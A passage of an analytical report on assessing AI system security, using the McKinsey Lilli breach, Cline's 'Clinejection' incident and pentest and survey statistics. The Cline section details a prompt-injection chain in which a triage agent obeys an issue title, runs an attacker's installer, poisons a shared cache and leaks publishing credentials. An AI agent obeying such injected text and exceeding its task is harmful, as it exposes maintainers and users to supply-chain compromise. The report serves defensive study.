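Requiring a login for the endpoint keeps strangers out but doesn't by itself make the database command safe. If the software still copied field names, an employee or someone with a stolen password could use the same flaw. CodeWall says it verified that McKinsey had closed the endpoints and that all the issues were fixed before publication. Neither company has described how McKinsey changed the command or whether it moved the prompts elsewhere. Kiledjian also thinks nine days is a short time to look for similar flaws and earlier intruders.

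### Reached, read or stolen

Kiledjian mainly criticizes CodeWall for not separating the data its agent could have reached from the data it read or copied. CodeWall published no screenshots or examples of the requests it sent. Its totals could be counts of rows in database tables, which an agent can obtain without reading any messages. D'Angelo, in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, agrees that the public record supports the general account of the attack but not every figure. He co-founded Promptfoo, which also sells security tests for AI.

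| | What CodeWall says it could reach | What McKinsey has confirmed | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flaw | SQL injection without a login | A "vulnerability" in Lilli, fixed "within hours" | The exact steps, though Kiledjian and D'Angelo find the attack plausible |
| Chat messages | 46.5 million, in plain text | Nothing about the number | How many the agent read |
| Files | 728,000 | Nothing about the number | Whether an outsider could have opened them |
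| User accounts | 57,000 | Nothing about the number | What the agent could see in each account |
| Prompts and settings | 95 sets, with prompts that an attacker could rewrite | Nothing | Whether a change would have worked |

The number of messages is at least believable. If each prompt got one reply, 46.5 million messages over the 31 months from Lilli's launch to the break-in would mean about 750,000 prompts a month. McKinsey reported more than 500,000 prompts a month and growing.

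The number of files is more misleading. CodeWall had a list of file names, according to the Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*. A person close to McKinsey told the newspaper that the files themselves were stored separately and were "never at risk". CodeWall's post suggests otherwise by describing the names as download links for anyone who knew where to look. But CodeWall told the newspaper that its agent stopped trying to access files once it discovered the problems, so it may never have tested the links.

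Later accounts made the break-in sound worse. ECO's *Hacker invadiu ‘chatbot’ interno da McKinsey e identificou documentos sensíveis* (2026), a Portuguese news report, says CodeWall downloaded all 46.5 million messages. The consultancy Milliman writes that the agent extracted the "credentials" of 57,000 users, although CodeWall mentions only accounts. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1412* qualifies its claims with "reportedly" and "allegedly", but the only report it lists is CodeWall's post. Incident counts based on such records therefore partly reflect companies' descriptions of their own successes.

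*Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) says that McKinsey's investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that this researcher or anyone else without authorisation had accessed client data. The statement doesn't mention employees' messages, McKinsey's own research or the prompts. McKinsey had given this result to the press by 9 March, eight days after CodeWall's e-mail, and it hasn't published the forensic report or said how far back the logs went. The outside firm's involvement makes the assurance somewhat stronger than Microsoft's about EchoLeak, but readers still can't check whether an attacker found the flaw first.

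### What CodeWall sells and what it was allowed to do

CodeWall sells automated attack tests, and its post ends by inviting companies to become customers. Price, its only employee at the time, had a commercial interest in describing the flaw as hard for others to find and potentially disastrous. CodeWall also doesn't say in the post how many other companies the agent attacked without success, so this one result can't show how often such an agent finds something that a scanner misses.

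McKinsey hadn't hired CodeWall, but its public disclosure policy sets out how outside researchers should look for flaws and report them. Price told The Stack that "in our view" the policy counts as explicit authorisation to test within its guidelines. He asked McKinsey for safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action, only when he reported the flaw.

DHInsights' *Autonomous agent hacks McKinsey’s AI platform in two hours* (2026) adds that the policy belongs to a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting vulnerabilities, and covers "designated" McKinsey systems, but it doesn't show that Lilli was one of them. Kiledjian found no confirmation either, and argues that a disclosure policy doesn't give researchers blanket permission to explore a live database. McKinsey's statement refers to "this researcher or any other unauthorized third party", which, read literally, puts Price among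 the unauthorised, though Price describes the firm as friendly and professional throughout. CodeWall therefore had an invitation to test some of McKinsey's systems, but the public record doesn't establish that it had permission to test Lilli.

CodeWall also emphasises that its agent suggested McKinsey by itself, but Price told The Stack that he had asked a model for high-profile organisations with public disclosure guidelines, and that McKinsey met those criteria.

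### McKinsey's silence about earlier tests

CodeWall says that McKinsey's own scanners had found nothing in more than two years. Price told The Stack that penetration tests by outside firms had also missed the flaw, but he doesn't explain how he knows. McKinsey has neither confirmed nor denied his claim, and it hasn't said publicly which tests it ran on Lilli, when, or whether they included the endpoint that recorded searches.

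McKinsey described its general practice in its *Information Security Program Overview* (2025), dated a year before the break-in. The overview promises design reviews, code reviews and penetration tests before a product goes live and periodically afterwards. It also mentions penetration tests by an outside company, and a rule that systems deny all access unless someone has explicitly allowed it. An auditor could not have told from the overview alone whether McKinsey followed this programme for Lilli. If it did, several kinds of assessment missed an open endpoint that wrote to a live database, but if it didn't, the case is little evidence of how good those assessments are.

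### An ordinary flaw in an AI system

Some security specialists object to calling this an AI flaw. Rajat Rai, a security director at the Indian sports platform Dream11, told The Stack that it "wasn't an AI vulnerability at its core". Open documentation, missing logins and SQL injection are familiar problems in web applications. Kiledjian calls the label "AI platform hack" effective marketing. On this view, McKinsey needed better application security, and a separate AI assessment would have been a distraction.

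Rai replies that an attacker who can write to the prompts can change how Lilli reasons for everyone who uses it. D'Angelo similarly says that the way in was ordinary, but how far the damage could spread was specific to AI. Databases have always held some settings that control a company's decisions, such as a bank's interest rates, and someone who can edit those settings can also do damage without touching the code. But staff can compare a wrong interest rate with the correct one, whereas a system prompt affects thousands of differently worded answers, and nobody has a correct version of each to compare it with.

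Each side is right about part of the case, and their disagreement matters mainly for how companies divide the work. If the AI team tests only the model's replies and the application team treats prompts as minor settings, neither will check who can rewrite the prompts. After breaking into another organisation's AI deployment, the security company SRLabs similarly concluded that management focuses on the model first and the infrastructure around it second. Microsoft's red team also found old software flaws in AI products.

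The consequences aren't always specific to AI. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) compares Lilli with three databases from US retailer Sears's home-repair service, which a researcher found online without passwords. The databases held 3.7 million chat transcripts and 1.4 million audio recordings from the company's AI assistants. The assistants had created a large new store of private conversations, but the exposure was an ordinary data leak, remedied by requiring a password.

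### Which assessment would have caught it

An assessor working from a list of AI-only threats would probably not have found the flaw. OWASP's top ten for language models has no entry for SQL injection in the surrounding application. Even prolonged testing with hostile prompts in Lilli's chat window could have missed the endpoint that recorded searches. The entry on data and model poisoning might have led a thoughtful assessor to ask who could change the prompts, but not to examine field names.

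A conventional penetration test had a much better chance, because the attack depended on two mistakes and one was easy to find. A tester with the documentation could have used a simple script to call all 200 or so endpoints without logging in and list those that responded. This requires no knowledge of unusual SQL injection. To find the second mistake, a tester would also have to change field names, or a code reviewer would have to look for database commands built from parts of a request. If outside testers did miss both mistakes, as Price claims, the endpoint may have been outside their scope or newer than their last test.

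Even a penetration test that found the flaw might have understated the danger. Under CVSS 3.1, a flaw this easy to exploit scores 7.5 if it has a high impact on confidentiality alone and 9.1 if it also has a high impact on data integrity. The score would be 9.1 whether the attacker could alter invoices or Lilli's instructions.

A threat model of the whole system would have addressed that gap. Its diagram would have shown web requests and the model's instructions going into the same database, and the "tampering" question in STRIDE would have led reviewers to consider whether an attacker could change those instructions. The diagram wouldn't have shown how the code handled field names, but McKinsey could still have used it to decide to store the instructions separately, or to deny the web application's account permission to change them. The same SQL injection would then have exposed messages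 but not changed Lilli's instructions. A threat model limited to the processes that use generative AI, as in the Hamburg study, could have excluded the endpoint that recorded searches.

Wharton advises companies to map where each AI system keeps its prompts, store earlier versions and make sure staff can detect and reverse unauthorised changes. It also advises them to ask after any break-in whether someone has altered the model's behaviour. McKinsey could answer that question by comparing its current prompts with a trusted copy, if it has one, but it hasn't said whether it did.

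## The reported flaw that Cline did not fix in time

Cline, the maker of an AI coding assistant, left a reported flaw open for 39 days, whereas McKinsey closed Lilli's open endpoints the day after CodeWall reported them. Eight days after Cline acted, someone used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorised version of its software. A researcher had found the flaw about four weeks before the first known attack, so the failures were in repairing it and checking the repair.

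### From a problem report to the publishing credentials

Cline's assistant is open source and works mostly inside code editors such as VS Code. The company has announced five million installs. The maintainers develop the assistant on GitHub, where anyone with an account can report a problem. On 21 December 2025, they added an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 to sort and answer these reports.

Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw, explains in *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) how an attacker could get from a problem report to the credentials that Cline uses to publish software:

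1. *Entry:* The attacker opens a report. By default, only people who can edit a project can start this kind of agent, but Cline had opened it to everyone.
2. *Injection:* The title of the report goes straight into the agent's prompt. A title that resembles an error message can tell the agent to install a helper program before it continues.
3. *Commands:* The agent can run commands, so it installs the program. The attacker's script starts automatically during installation, and the model never sees what the script does.
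4. *Shared cache:* The sorting job can't change Cline's code or read the publishing credentials. But it shares a cache, a store of files that automated jobs reuse to save time, with the job that publishes a test version of Cline every night. The script replaces some of those files with tampered ones.
5. *Credentials:* The nightly job loads the tampered files, and the attacker's code copies the credentials for three of the four sites on which Cline publishes. The fourth, for JetBrains editors, has a separate project and its own credentials, which this attack couldn't reach.

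The nightly credentials also worked for ordinary releases. An attacker who had them could have sent an update to every user whose editor installs updates automatically.

Only the prompt injection exploits a weakness of language models, and the other steps in the attack are conventional. Khan says that GitHub made the cache attack much easier on 20 November 2025 by changing how it clears old files. An assessment done correctly in early November could therefore have underestimated the risk of a shared cache.

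Khan tried the injection on his own copy of the project and reports that Claude obeyed every time, but he doesn't say how many times he tried. The same model had the lowest attack success rate, 0.5%, in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe. Both results can be right, because the competition's average includes thousands of failed attempts, while Khan needed only one wording that worked. Installing a helper program is also a normal part of software work, so the instruction probably looked less suspicious than most.

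### The sequence of events

| Date | Event | Days since Khan's report |
|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the agent | −11 |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately | 0 |
| 28 January | Someone opens the first known hostile report | 27 |
| 31 January to 3 February | Nightly jobs fail in ways that suggest tampering | 30 to 33 |
| 9 February | Khan publishes; Cline removes the agent but deletes the wrong npm credential | 39 |
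| 10 February | An anonymous e-mail warns Khan that stolen credentials still work | 40 |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has revoked all of them | 41 |
| 17 February | Someone publishes the unauthorised release | 47 |

Khan first reported the flaw through GitHub's private reporting form and e-mailed Cline's security contact the same day. He wrote to a developer on 8 January and to the chief executive on 18 January, and sent another e-mail on 7 February. The only reply he records from those weeks is a ticket number.

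Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes of the flaw becoming public, so nearly all of the 39 days was waiting time. The hostile report of 28 January came 12 days before the removal. The unauthorised release came 8 days after the removal, when Cline believed the old credentials no longer worked.

### The unauthorised release

The release was version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program, which programmers install from npm, a public site for JavaScript software. It did not affect Cline's editor extensions. According to OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), the official advisory, version 2.3.0 appeared at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time. Cline published a corrected version at 11:23 and marked 2.3.0 as obsolete at 11:30. The only substantial change in 2.3.0 was an added instruction to install OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent that can run commands and read files.

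The usual figure of about 4,000 downloads comes from the security company StepSecurity (Likhith, 2026, *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*). It fits the normal traffic, which was 418,545 downloads in the month up to 17 February (Plate, 2026, *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*), or about 4,650 every eight hours on average. The number of people affected could be much lower, because automated systems also download packages. Microsoft's analysts saw only a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day (The Hacker News, February 2026).

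StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the release after 14 minutes, partly because a user account had published it, whereas Cline's automated system had published earlier versions. Cline could have set up a similar alarm for anything published under its own name. It took almost eight hours to replace the release, though Likhith doesn't say when StepSecurity told Cline about the problem.

The advisory rates the incident's severity as low, but Likhith describes OpenClaw as a lasting foothold for an attacker. That depends largely on OpenClaw's background service running. Plate points out that the release didn't start the service, and thinks the attack looks more like a prank. The low rating fits the damage done but understates the attacker's access, because the same credential would have let them publish a version that stole passwords.

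### What is known about the attacker

Cline has confirmed that an unauthorised party used its npm credential. Most of what is known about the earlier steps comes from *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026). Bargury used an AI forensics tool to search public archives of GitHub activity and recovered the deleted report of 28 January. The report came from an account whose name imitated GitHub's own, and its title closely followed the wording of Khan's tests.

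Khan had tested on a public copy of the project. Bargury found that anyone could read the test reports there from 2 January. He infers that the attacker copied them, which is likely given how similar the wording is.

The failed nightly jobs suggest that the attack went further. They showed a sign typical of Cacheract, a tool Khan had written and published to demonstrate this type of cache attack. Khan thinks someone tampered with the cache, but he couldn't establish whether they got in through the sorting agent.

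The theft itself is an inference, because the script that the hostile report pointed to is gone and no public record shows it copying a credential. Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), explains how an attacker could have reached the credentials through the agent and says that a third party used one of them, but it does not state that the credential was stolen this way. Other accounts are less cautious, though the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* qualifies the break-in with "reportedly". That entry lists five reports, including Cline's, so it has a firmer basis than the database's entry on Lilli.

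Bargury is highly confident that the account's owner was a bug bounty hunter, someone who looks for flaws in return for rewards. The same account had probed a test project at the software company New Relic the day before, and the OpenClaw release did little harm. Still, publishing unauthorised software to thousands of machines goes well beyond testing. It also isn't certain that one person opened the report, sent the anonymous e-mail and published the release. Such investigations can easily go wrong. Bargury had to revise the findings of his earlier post, *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline’s Supply-Chain Compromise*, after Khan identified two of the accounts as his own.

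Cline's evidence that nothing else happened is better than Microsoft's or McKinsey's. Rizwan reports that the company traced every release since 21 December on four distribution channels and compared the npm packages from the original exposure period with the source code, file by file. It found no other unauthorised release. Outsiders can repeat much of this work because the code and packages are public, but they can't as easily check Rizwan's statement that nobody accessed users' data.

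### A review before the agent went live

The maintainers could have learned of the danger from the agent's documentation. Anthropic's *Security* page from October 2025 labels the setting that lets anyone start the agent "RISKY" and restricts it to jobs with extremely limited permissions. Daelman's *PromptPwnd* calls the same setting "extremely dangerous". His company, Aikido, also released free rules for detecting such configurations, and Cline could have run them in a few minutes.

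Anthropic didn't always follow its own warning. The Hacker News (2026) reported in June that the company's example of a sorting agent had shipped with the risky setting switched on. A developer who copied the example could have missed the warning.

A threat model would have had to cover both the injection and the agent's ability to run commands. The three methods in the Hamburg study all missed excessive agency, so a team using one of them might have noticed only the injection. The threat model would also have had to include the nightly release as well as the sorting job, because the danger of the shared cache was visible only when a diagram showed both. Cline had limited the sorting job's permissions on GitHub, so a reviewer who looked at that job alone could reasonably have concluded that an attacker would gain little.

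Other projects have similar weaknesses. Microsoft has observed injection attempts in public projects that use AI tools from several vendors. RyotaK writes in *Poisoning Claude Code* (2026) that attackers exploited variants of these misconfigurations before June 2026.

### Narrower permissions

An agent that sorts problem reports has to read them and write replies or labels, but it has no obvious need to run arbitrary commands. Khan recommends taking away its ability to run commands and change files, leaving only file reading and the few GitHub functions the job requires. With those limits, a malicious report title could still have produced a bad reply, but it could not have started the attacker's script.

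This would probably have been the easiest way to stop the attack, and it doesn't depend on the model recognising one. Rizwan accepts the point, comparing Cline's configuration to letting every GitHub user run commands. Cline has removed the sorting agent and says any replacement will be read-only.

Two other changes would have protected the credentials even after a successful injection. Cline could have stopped using the cache in release jobs, which would have added a few minutes to each release, and it could have given the nightly version credentials that didn't work for the main product. Cline has made the first change.

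Cline told Khan that ordinary releases already required a maintainer's approval, which had reduced the exposure. But that approval was part of Cline's own release process, so someone with the npm credential could skip it by publishing directly.

### Someone to read the reports

Google had the same kind of flaw in the project for its Gemini command-line tool and fixed it within four days of Aikido's report. If Cline had acted as quickly, it would have removed its agent by 5 January, 23 days before the first known hostile report. Even with a three-week delay, Cline would have removed the agent before that hostile report.

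To act on Khan's report, Cline needed only one person who read the security inbox and had the authority to switch off the agent. This would have caused the maintainers some inconvenience while they checked whether Khan was right. Khan notes that Cline advertised its compliance with SOC 2, a standard for outside audits of a company's controls. Evidently that compliance didn't ensure that anyone answered emails to the address on the company's trust page.

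On 11 February Cline admitted to Khan that its response time had been "unacceptable". Two weeks later, Rizwan said the company was still setting up a formal process for handling reports of security flaws, with deadlines and a monitored inbox. Cline was also arranging for outside security firms to audit its automated build and release systems.

### Proof that the old credential was dead

When Cline replaced its credentials on 9 February, it changed the two for editor extensions but deleted the wrong one for npm. Its staff then checked npm's management page, which showed no active credentials. According to Rizwan, that page didn't display the credential they should have deleted.

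The next day, an anonymous e-mailer claimed to have npm and OpenVSX credentials that still worked, and Khan forwarded the claim to Cline. Cline replied that it had revoked everything and had found no unauthorised releases. There had been none at that point, but checking past releases can't reveal a stolen credential that nobody has used yet. The npm credential remained valid for six more days.

Trying to log in to npm with the old credential would have shown whether it still worked. Cline now requires staff to verify a replacement against the actual credential, by testing that it no longer works or by matching its fingerprint, and no longer accepts a management page as proof.

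Cline could also have made the mistake harmless by turning off publishing with long-lived credentials. Plate infers from the package's records that the company had already set up a safer method, in which npm accepts releases from a project's automated system using short-lived credentials, but had apparently left the older method on. Cline now publishes to npm only through the safer method, so it has no long-lived npm credential to steal.

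### The dispute over public disclosure

Cline acted on the flaw within half an hour of Khan's public post, after 39 days in which his private messages had failed to get it to act. In the post, Khan also told users to switch off automatic updates. Willison (2026), in *6th March 2026*, blames Cline's slow handling of the report, and Cline conceded that the report should not have required public disclosure.

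Critics of such disclosure can point out that Khan described a working attack on a product with millions of users while the flaw was still open, and that a tool for the cache attack was already available. If Cline's maintainers had been asleep, attackers could have had hours to exploit the flaw. Publication may also prompt a thief to act before the owner replaces the credentials. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after Khan published, a sequence that seems to support the critics. Snyk is a security partner of Cline's, though it also mentions the earlier signs of tampering.

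The attacker probably did not learn the method from the post, because the hostile report came 12 days before the post was published. Someone who first learned of the flaw from the post would have had about 30 minutes to get into the sorting job, and would then have needed a nightly release to load the tampered files before Cline stopped using the cache.

Publication probably prevented greater harm. If the attacker had already copied all three credentials, which seems likely but isn't proven, they could have sent an update to users of the editor extension at any time until 9 February. The post led Cline to replace the credentials for that extension, leaving the attacker with only the one for the command-line program.

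Khan's public test copy is harder to defend. If Bargury is right, an attacker learned from it how to exploit the flaw one day after Khan's confidential report. Aikido tested its attack on Google in a private copy, and Khan could have done the same. He could also have first published a warning without the details, or asked GitHub to help him reach Cline. Neither step appears in his timeline. Anyone could read the agent's configuration in Cline's public code, so a bare warning might not have kept the method secret for long, but it would have given Cline some time to respond before attackers had full instructions.

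## What surveys and testing records show

Cline and McKinsey drew attention because something went wrong, so their cases can't show how often assessment works. Surveys and the records of testing companies cover hundreds or thousands of organisations, including many that never made the news. Most of this evidence comes from companies that sell security services or advice, and little of it measures whether system owners found flaws before attackers did.

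### How many organisations assess their AI tools

The share of organisations that assess the security of AI tools before deploying them rose from 37% to 64% in a year, according to the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026). In the newer survey, 40% of organisations review their tools periodically, 24% assess them only once, and about a third have no assessment process.

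For the newer figures, the World Economic Forum surveyed 804 qualified respondents in 92 countries between 25 August and 1 October 2025. About two-thirds were senior executives, including 316 heads of information security and 105 chief executives. The Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025) had only 321 qualified respondents. The rise from the earlier figures is too large to be due to chance alone, but some of it may reflect a different mix of respondents. Board Agenda (2026) notes that the Forum wrote the 2026 report with Accenture, a consulting firm that sells security services.

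The World Economic Forum asked whether each organisation had "a process in place", which measures activity rather than flaws found. An employer could answer yes whether it sent the maker of its recruiting assistant a two-page questionnaire or attacked the assistant with 300 hostile CVs.

The answers also depend heavily on who is asked and how. In early 2025, the testing company Cobalt commissioned a survey of 450 security staff and managers. Cobalt's *State of LLM Security Report 2025* (2025) reports that 66% of organisations regularly test their generative AI products, far above the Forum's 40% for periodic reviews later that year. Seniority may also affect the answers. In Cobalt's next survey, 57% of top executives said their organisation consistently met its deadlines for repairing flaws, but only 15% of the people doing the work agreed. If executives are equally optimistic about assessment,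 the Forum's 64% is too high.

### Regular assessment and business value

Gartner's *Regular AI System Assessments Triple the Likelihood of High GenAI Value* (2025) reports that organisations that regularly assess their AI systems are over three times as likely to get high value from generative AI. Gartner, a research and advisory company, surveyed 360 people in May and June 2025. They worked for organisations with at least 250 employees, in every industry except IT software.

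This doesn't show that assessment finds flaws. The respondents reported business value, such as time or money saved, and the assessments covered "performance and compliance". An employer could check that its recruiting assistant ranks applicants accurately and keeps the required records without ever testing it on a CV written to manipulate it.

It doesn't even show that assessment creates value, because well-run companies may be more likely both to assess their systems and to profit from them. Statisticians call this confounding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of well-run companies and 10% of badly run ones get high value, and that assessment makes no difference to either:

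| | Assess regularly | Don't assess regularly |
|---|---|---|
| Well-run companies | 90, of which 54 get high value | 10, of which 6 get high value |
| Badly run companies | 10, of which 1 gets high value | 90, of which 9 get high value |
| All companies | 55 of 100 | 15 of 100 |

The companies that assess are 3.7 times as likely to get high value, although assessing did nothing for them.

Gartner's other results make this explanation more plausible. Organisations that train staff in the ethics of generative AI are 1.7 times as likely to report higher value, those that buy AI governance products from outside suppliers are 1.9 times as likely, and those that can extend generative AI beyond low-risk uses and trusted users are 3.3 times as likely. In the last case, the value could easily have come first, since a company whose assistant already saves money has good reason to give it to more people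 and more money to spend on audits. Gartner also sells advice on AI governance, so it benefits if companies conclude that governance is worthwhile.

### What penetration testers find

Testing records are better evidence because they count flaws that someone found. The largest set comes from Cobalt, which sells penetration tests. For the Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026), an independent research firm analysed more than 16,500 of Cobalt's tests at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years. The table compares the results with those in the Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2025* (2025):

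| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk share of findings, AI tests | 32% | 32% |
| High-risk share of findings, all tests | 13% | 12% |
| High-risk AI findings fixed | 21% | 38% |
| All findings fixed | 48% | 52% |

The 32% is a share of findings, not of systems. A test that finds one serious flaw and two trivial ones has a high-risk share of 33%, while a much worse system with eight serious flaws and 17 trivial ones has 32%. Cobalt's customers also choose what it tests, and they may pick the AI systems that worry them most.

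The share of severe findings also depends on how people report flaws. HackerOne's *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis* (2026) reports that 32% of validated findings on its bug bounty platform in March 2026 were critical or high. That figure covers all software, but it equals Cobalt's figure for AI alone. Researchers who earn more for severe flaws have little reason to report trivial ones. Cobalt's comparison between its AI tests and its other tests is therefore more informative than the 32% alone.

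Many of the flaws weren't specific to AI. In Cobalt's AI tests in 2024, the most common finding was SQL injection (19.4%), followed by unsafe output handling (14.5%) and prompt injection (11.5%). Stored cross-site scripting, in which a web page saves an attacker's script and runs it in visitors' browsers, accounted for 9.7%. So at least 29% of the findings were ordinary web flaws, like the one in Lilli. Cobalt's *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026) nevertheless argues that companies that fold AI tests into their web testing miss the AI attack surface "entirely". Cobalt sells separate AI tests, so it benefits from that conclusion, and its own data suggest that buyers need both AI and web tests.

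### Most serious AI findings stay open

Organisations have repaired only 38% of the high-risk flaws found in Cobalt's AI tests, the lowest share for any type of test. Across all tests, the typical organisation repairs 86% of its high-risk findings. The AI figure is up from 21% in the earlier edition, but Cobalt began testing language-model applications only in 2022, so both editions probably include most of the same early tests. Some of the rise could therefore come from late repairs of old flaws.

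Cobalt's chief technology officer, Gunter Ollman, blames flaws in the models, which customers often can't fix (Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*). This is probably part of the reason, but customers can fix SQL injection without waiting for a model developer, and they can remove the e-mail tool from an assistant that is vulnerable to prompt injection. If Cobalt still counts the prompt injection flaw as open because the model is still vulnerable, the 38% understates how many customers have protected themselves.

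Average repair times can also be misleading because they leave out flaws that haven't been fixed. In the 2025 edition, customers took an average of 19 days to fix serious AI flaws, the shortest time for any type of test, but they had fixed only 21% of them. A company that fixes two easy flaws within a week and ignores eight hard ones has an average repair time of seven days or less.

Cobalt's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) compares organisations using a better measure, the half-life, which is the time it takes to fix half of all findings, counting those still open. For high-risk findings in all kinds of software, the half-life is 10 days for the best tenth of organisations and 249 days for the worst tenth. Both groups start with a similar share of high-risk findings, so they differ mostly in what happens after the test.

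Cobalt credits continuous testing programmes with faster repairs. Organisations with these programmes fix 45% of critical findings within three days, compared with 10% for those that test mainly for compliance. As in Gartner's survey, the comparison may be confounded, because a company with enough engineers to test continuously probably also has enough to make repairs. The low repair rate for AI is harder to dismiss as marketing, and it suggests that many customers pay to learn about serious flaws and then leave them unfixed.

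### More reports without more flaws per programme

Reports of AI vulnerabilities can rise because of more testing rather than greater danger. HackerOne (2025) announced a 210% rise in such reports, but the number of programmes that included AI rose by 270% over the same period. If those figures cover comparable programmes, reports per programme fell by about 16% (3.1 ÷ 3.7 = 0.84).

A year later, HackerOne (2026) reported that valid reports of flaws in AI systems had grown by 222% in two years. Reports of system prompt leakage rose the most, by 557%, followed by misinformation, at 455%. If the two editions count reports in the same way, almost all the two-year growth came in the first year. The rise could mean that AI systems are getting worse, that more people are testing them, or that companies have started paying for reports of flaws they used to ignore.

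The newer edition draws on 92,194 valid reports and a survey of 111 security leaders. For all software, the average time to resolve a report fell from 135 to 62 days in two years, while the number of valid reports still open rose by 131%. Both can happen when reports arrive faster than owners can resolve them. HackerOne sells help with finding and fixing flaws, so a growing backlog is good for its business. Its figures don't show how long AI flaws stay open.

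### Breach surveys without a comparison group

Another way to judge assessment would be to check whether companies that assess their systems suffer fewer attacks. IBM's annual report, the best-known source on breaches, can't be used for this comparison. IBM (2026), which sells security software and services, sponsored a study of 602 organisations, all of which had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. More than 20% reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications. The most common causes were compromised interfaces, applications or plug-ins (27%) and badly configured cloud services (27%), which fits Cobalt's finding that many flaws are in the systems around the model.

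IBM's headline figure, that one in four malicious breaches was "AI-enabled", counts breaches in which the attackers used AI, for example to fake a manager's voice. It includes victims that had no AI system of their own, so it does not measure attacks on AI systems.

Every organisation in the study had a breach, so the study can't show what organisations without breaches did differently. PYMNTS's *IBM Finds Improper Controls in 97% of AI-Related Data Breaches* reports that, in the 2025 edition, 97% of the organisations with an AI-related incident lacked proper controls on access to AI. Whether this supports access controls depends on how many unaffected organisations also lacked them. If only half did, the case for controls would be strong, but if 97% did, the controls would have made no visible difference.

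Cobalt's survey includes organisations with and without incidents. One in five respondents said they'd had a security incident involving a language model in the past year, 18% were unsure and 19% preferred not to say, so the true share could be anywhere from about 20% to 57%.

Some incidents also involve "shadow AI", which no assessment would have covered because staff use it without their employer's approval. For example, a recruiter who pastes CVs into a personal chatbot account could expose them even if the employer has thoroughly tested its official recruiting assistant. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports that shadow AI was involved in 43% of security incidents in IBM's newest study, more than double the previous year's share.

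### How soon attackers use a disclosed flaw

Once a flaw in a widely used product becomes public, owners try to fix it before attackers exploit it. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counts 495 flaws, in all kinds of software, that attackers were first known to exploit in the first half of 2026. Twenty-eight were in AI systems, including OpenClaw and Langflow, a tool for building agents. Attackers who got in through Langflow collected passwords and access keys and installed programs to mine cryptocurrency.

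Exploitation began on or before the day the CVE entry appeared for 23% of the 495 flaws, and within a month afterward for another 15%. The median delay was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. These figures cover only exploited flaws, and most published flaws are never exploited. VulnCheck counted only 1.4 newly exploited flaws for every 100 published in the same six months.

Reports on AI software often feature much shorter delays:

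- SC Media's *Critical Langflow RCE vulnerability exploited within 20 hours* (2026) describes a Langflow flaw that let attackers run code without logging in. The first attack to extract sensitive data came about 25 hours after disclosure.
- The Hacker News (2026) reports that attackers exploited a flaw in Marimo, a programming notebook for data science, within 10 hours. One of its connections didn't check whether the user had logged in.
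- Sysdig (2026) recorded a scanner looking for a flaw in PraisonAI, another tool for building agents, 3 hours and 44 minutes after the advisory appeared.

All three observations come from Sysdig, which sells cloud security and runs decoy servers to attract attackers. They are probably accurate, but they are examples of unusually fast attacks rather than a representative sample. The scanner was only looking for vulnerable installations of PraisonAI, not breaking into them.

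Researchers disagree on whether attackers are getting faster. *SoK* (2026), a review of language models in vulnerability research, concludes that the time from disclosure to attack hasn't noticeably shortened. It relies on the catalogue of exploited flaws kept by the US agency CISA, which requires reliable evidence before listing a flaw and lists far fewer than VulnCheck does. VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 of the 495 flaws on its list against its decoys, but CISA had listed only 12 of those 61. Even in VulnCheck's data, the number of flaws exploited within a month has stayed at about 200, so the shorter median time to attack may owe as much to the mix of older flaws as to faster attackers.

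Counting from the disclosure date also leaves out the time a flaw existed before it was disclosed. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) traced flaws in the software packages that language-model projects rely on. The median flaw had been in the code for 56 months before anyone disclosed it. Developers had fixed 69% of the flaws before disclosure and fixed another 28% afterwards, with a median delay of 25 days. Finding these flaws therefore took far longer than fixing them, whereas Cobalt's customers usually failed at the repair step. Fixes also help only those who install them, and 23% of the version ranges the projects specified were affected by known flaws.

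None of these dates cover a weakness in one company's own assistant, because nobody publishes an advisory for it.

### What better evidence would measure

As with Microsoft, the most direct measure is the share of serious flaws that a company finds before outsiders do. On its own, this share would make companies that discourage outside reports look better. A company with no address for security reports could truthfully claim to have found 100% of its known flaws. To make the share meaningful, companies would also have to publish how much outside testing took place.

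Owners should also record how long each flaw existed before anyone found it, and how long it then stayed open. For ordinary flaws, the code's history usually shows when the mistake was introduced. For prompt injection, this period could start on the day the company connected the tool that makes the injection harmful. Repair times should include flaws that are still unfixed, as Cobalt's half-life does. Such records are practical, since Google's Chrome browser already has public ones. *SoK* used them to calculate that the median outside report in 2025 took 44 days to fix. Makers of AI assistants could publish the same dates.

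To show that assessment causes the improvement, researchers would need a comparison group. A large company that can't test all 40 of its internal assistants at once could test and repair 20 chosen at random now and leave the other 20 for six months. Before the company tested the rest, an independent team could attack all 40 with equal effort, without knowing which had been tested. If the team broke into 4 of the tested assistants and 12 of the others, that would be good evidence that testing and repair had worked. Random selection within one company would avoid the confounding in Gartner's survey. Real attacks are rarer, so 40 assistants would be too few to show an effect on them, and several companies would have to pool their incident records.

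### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

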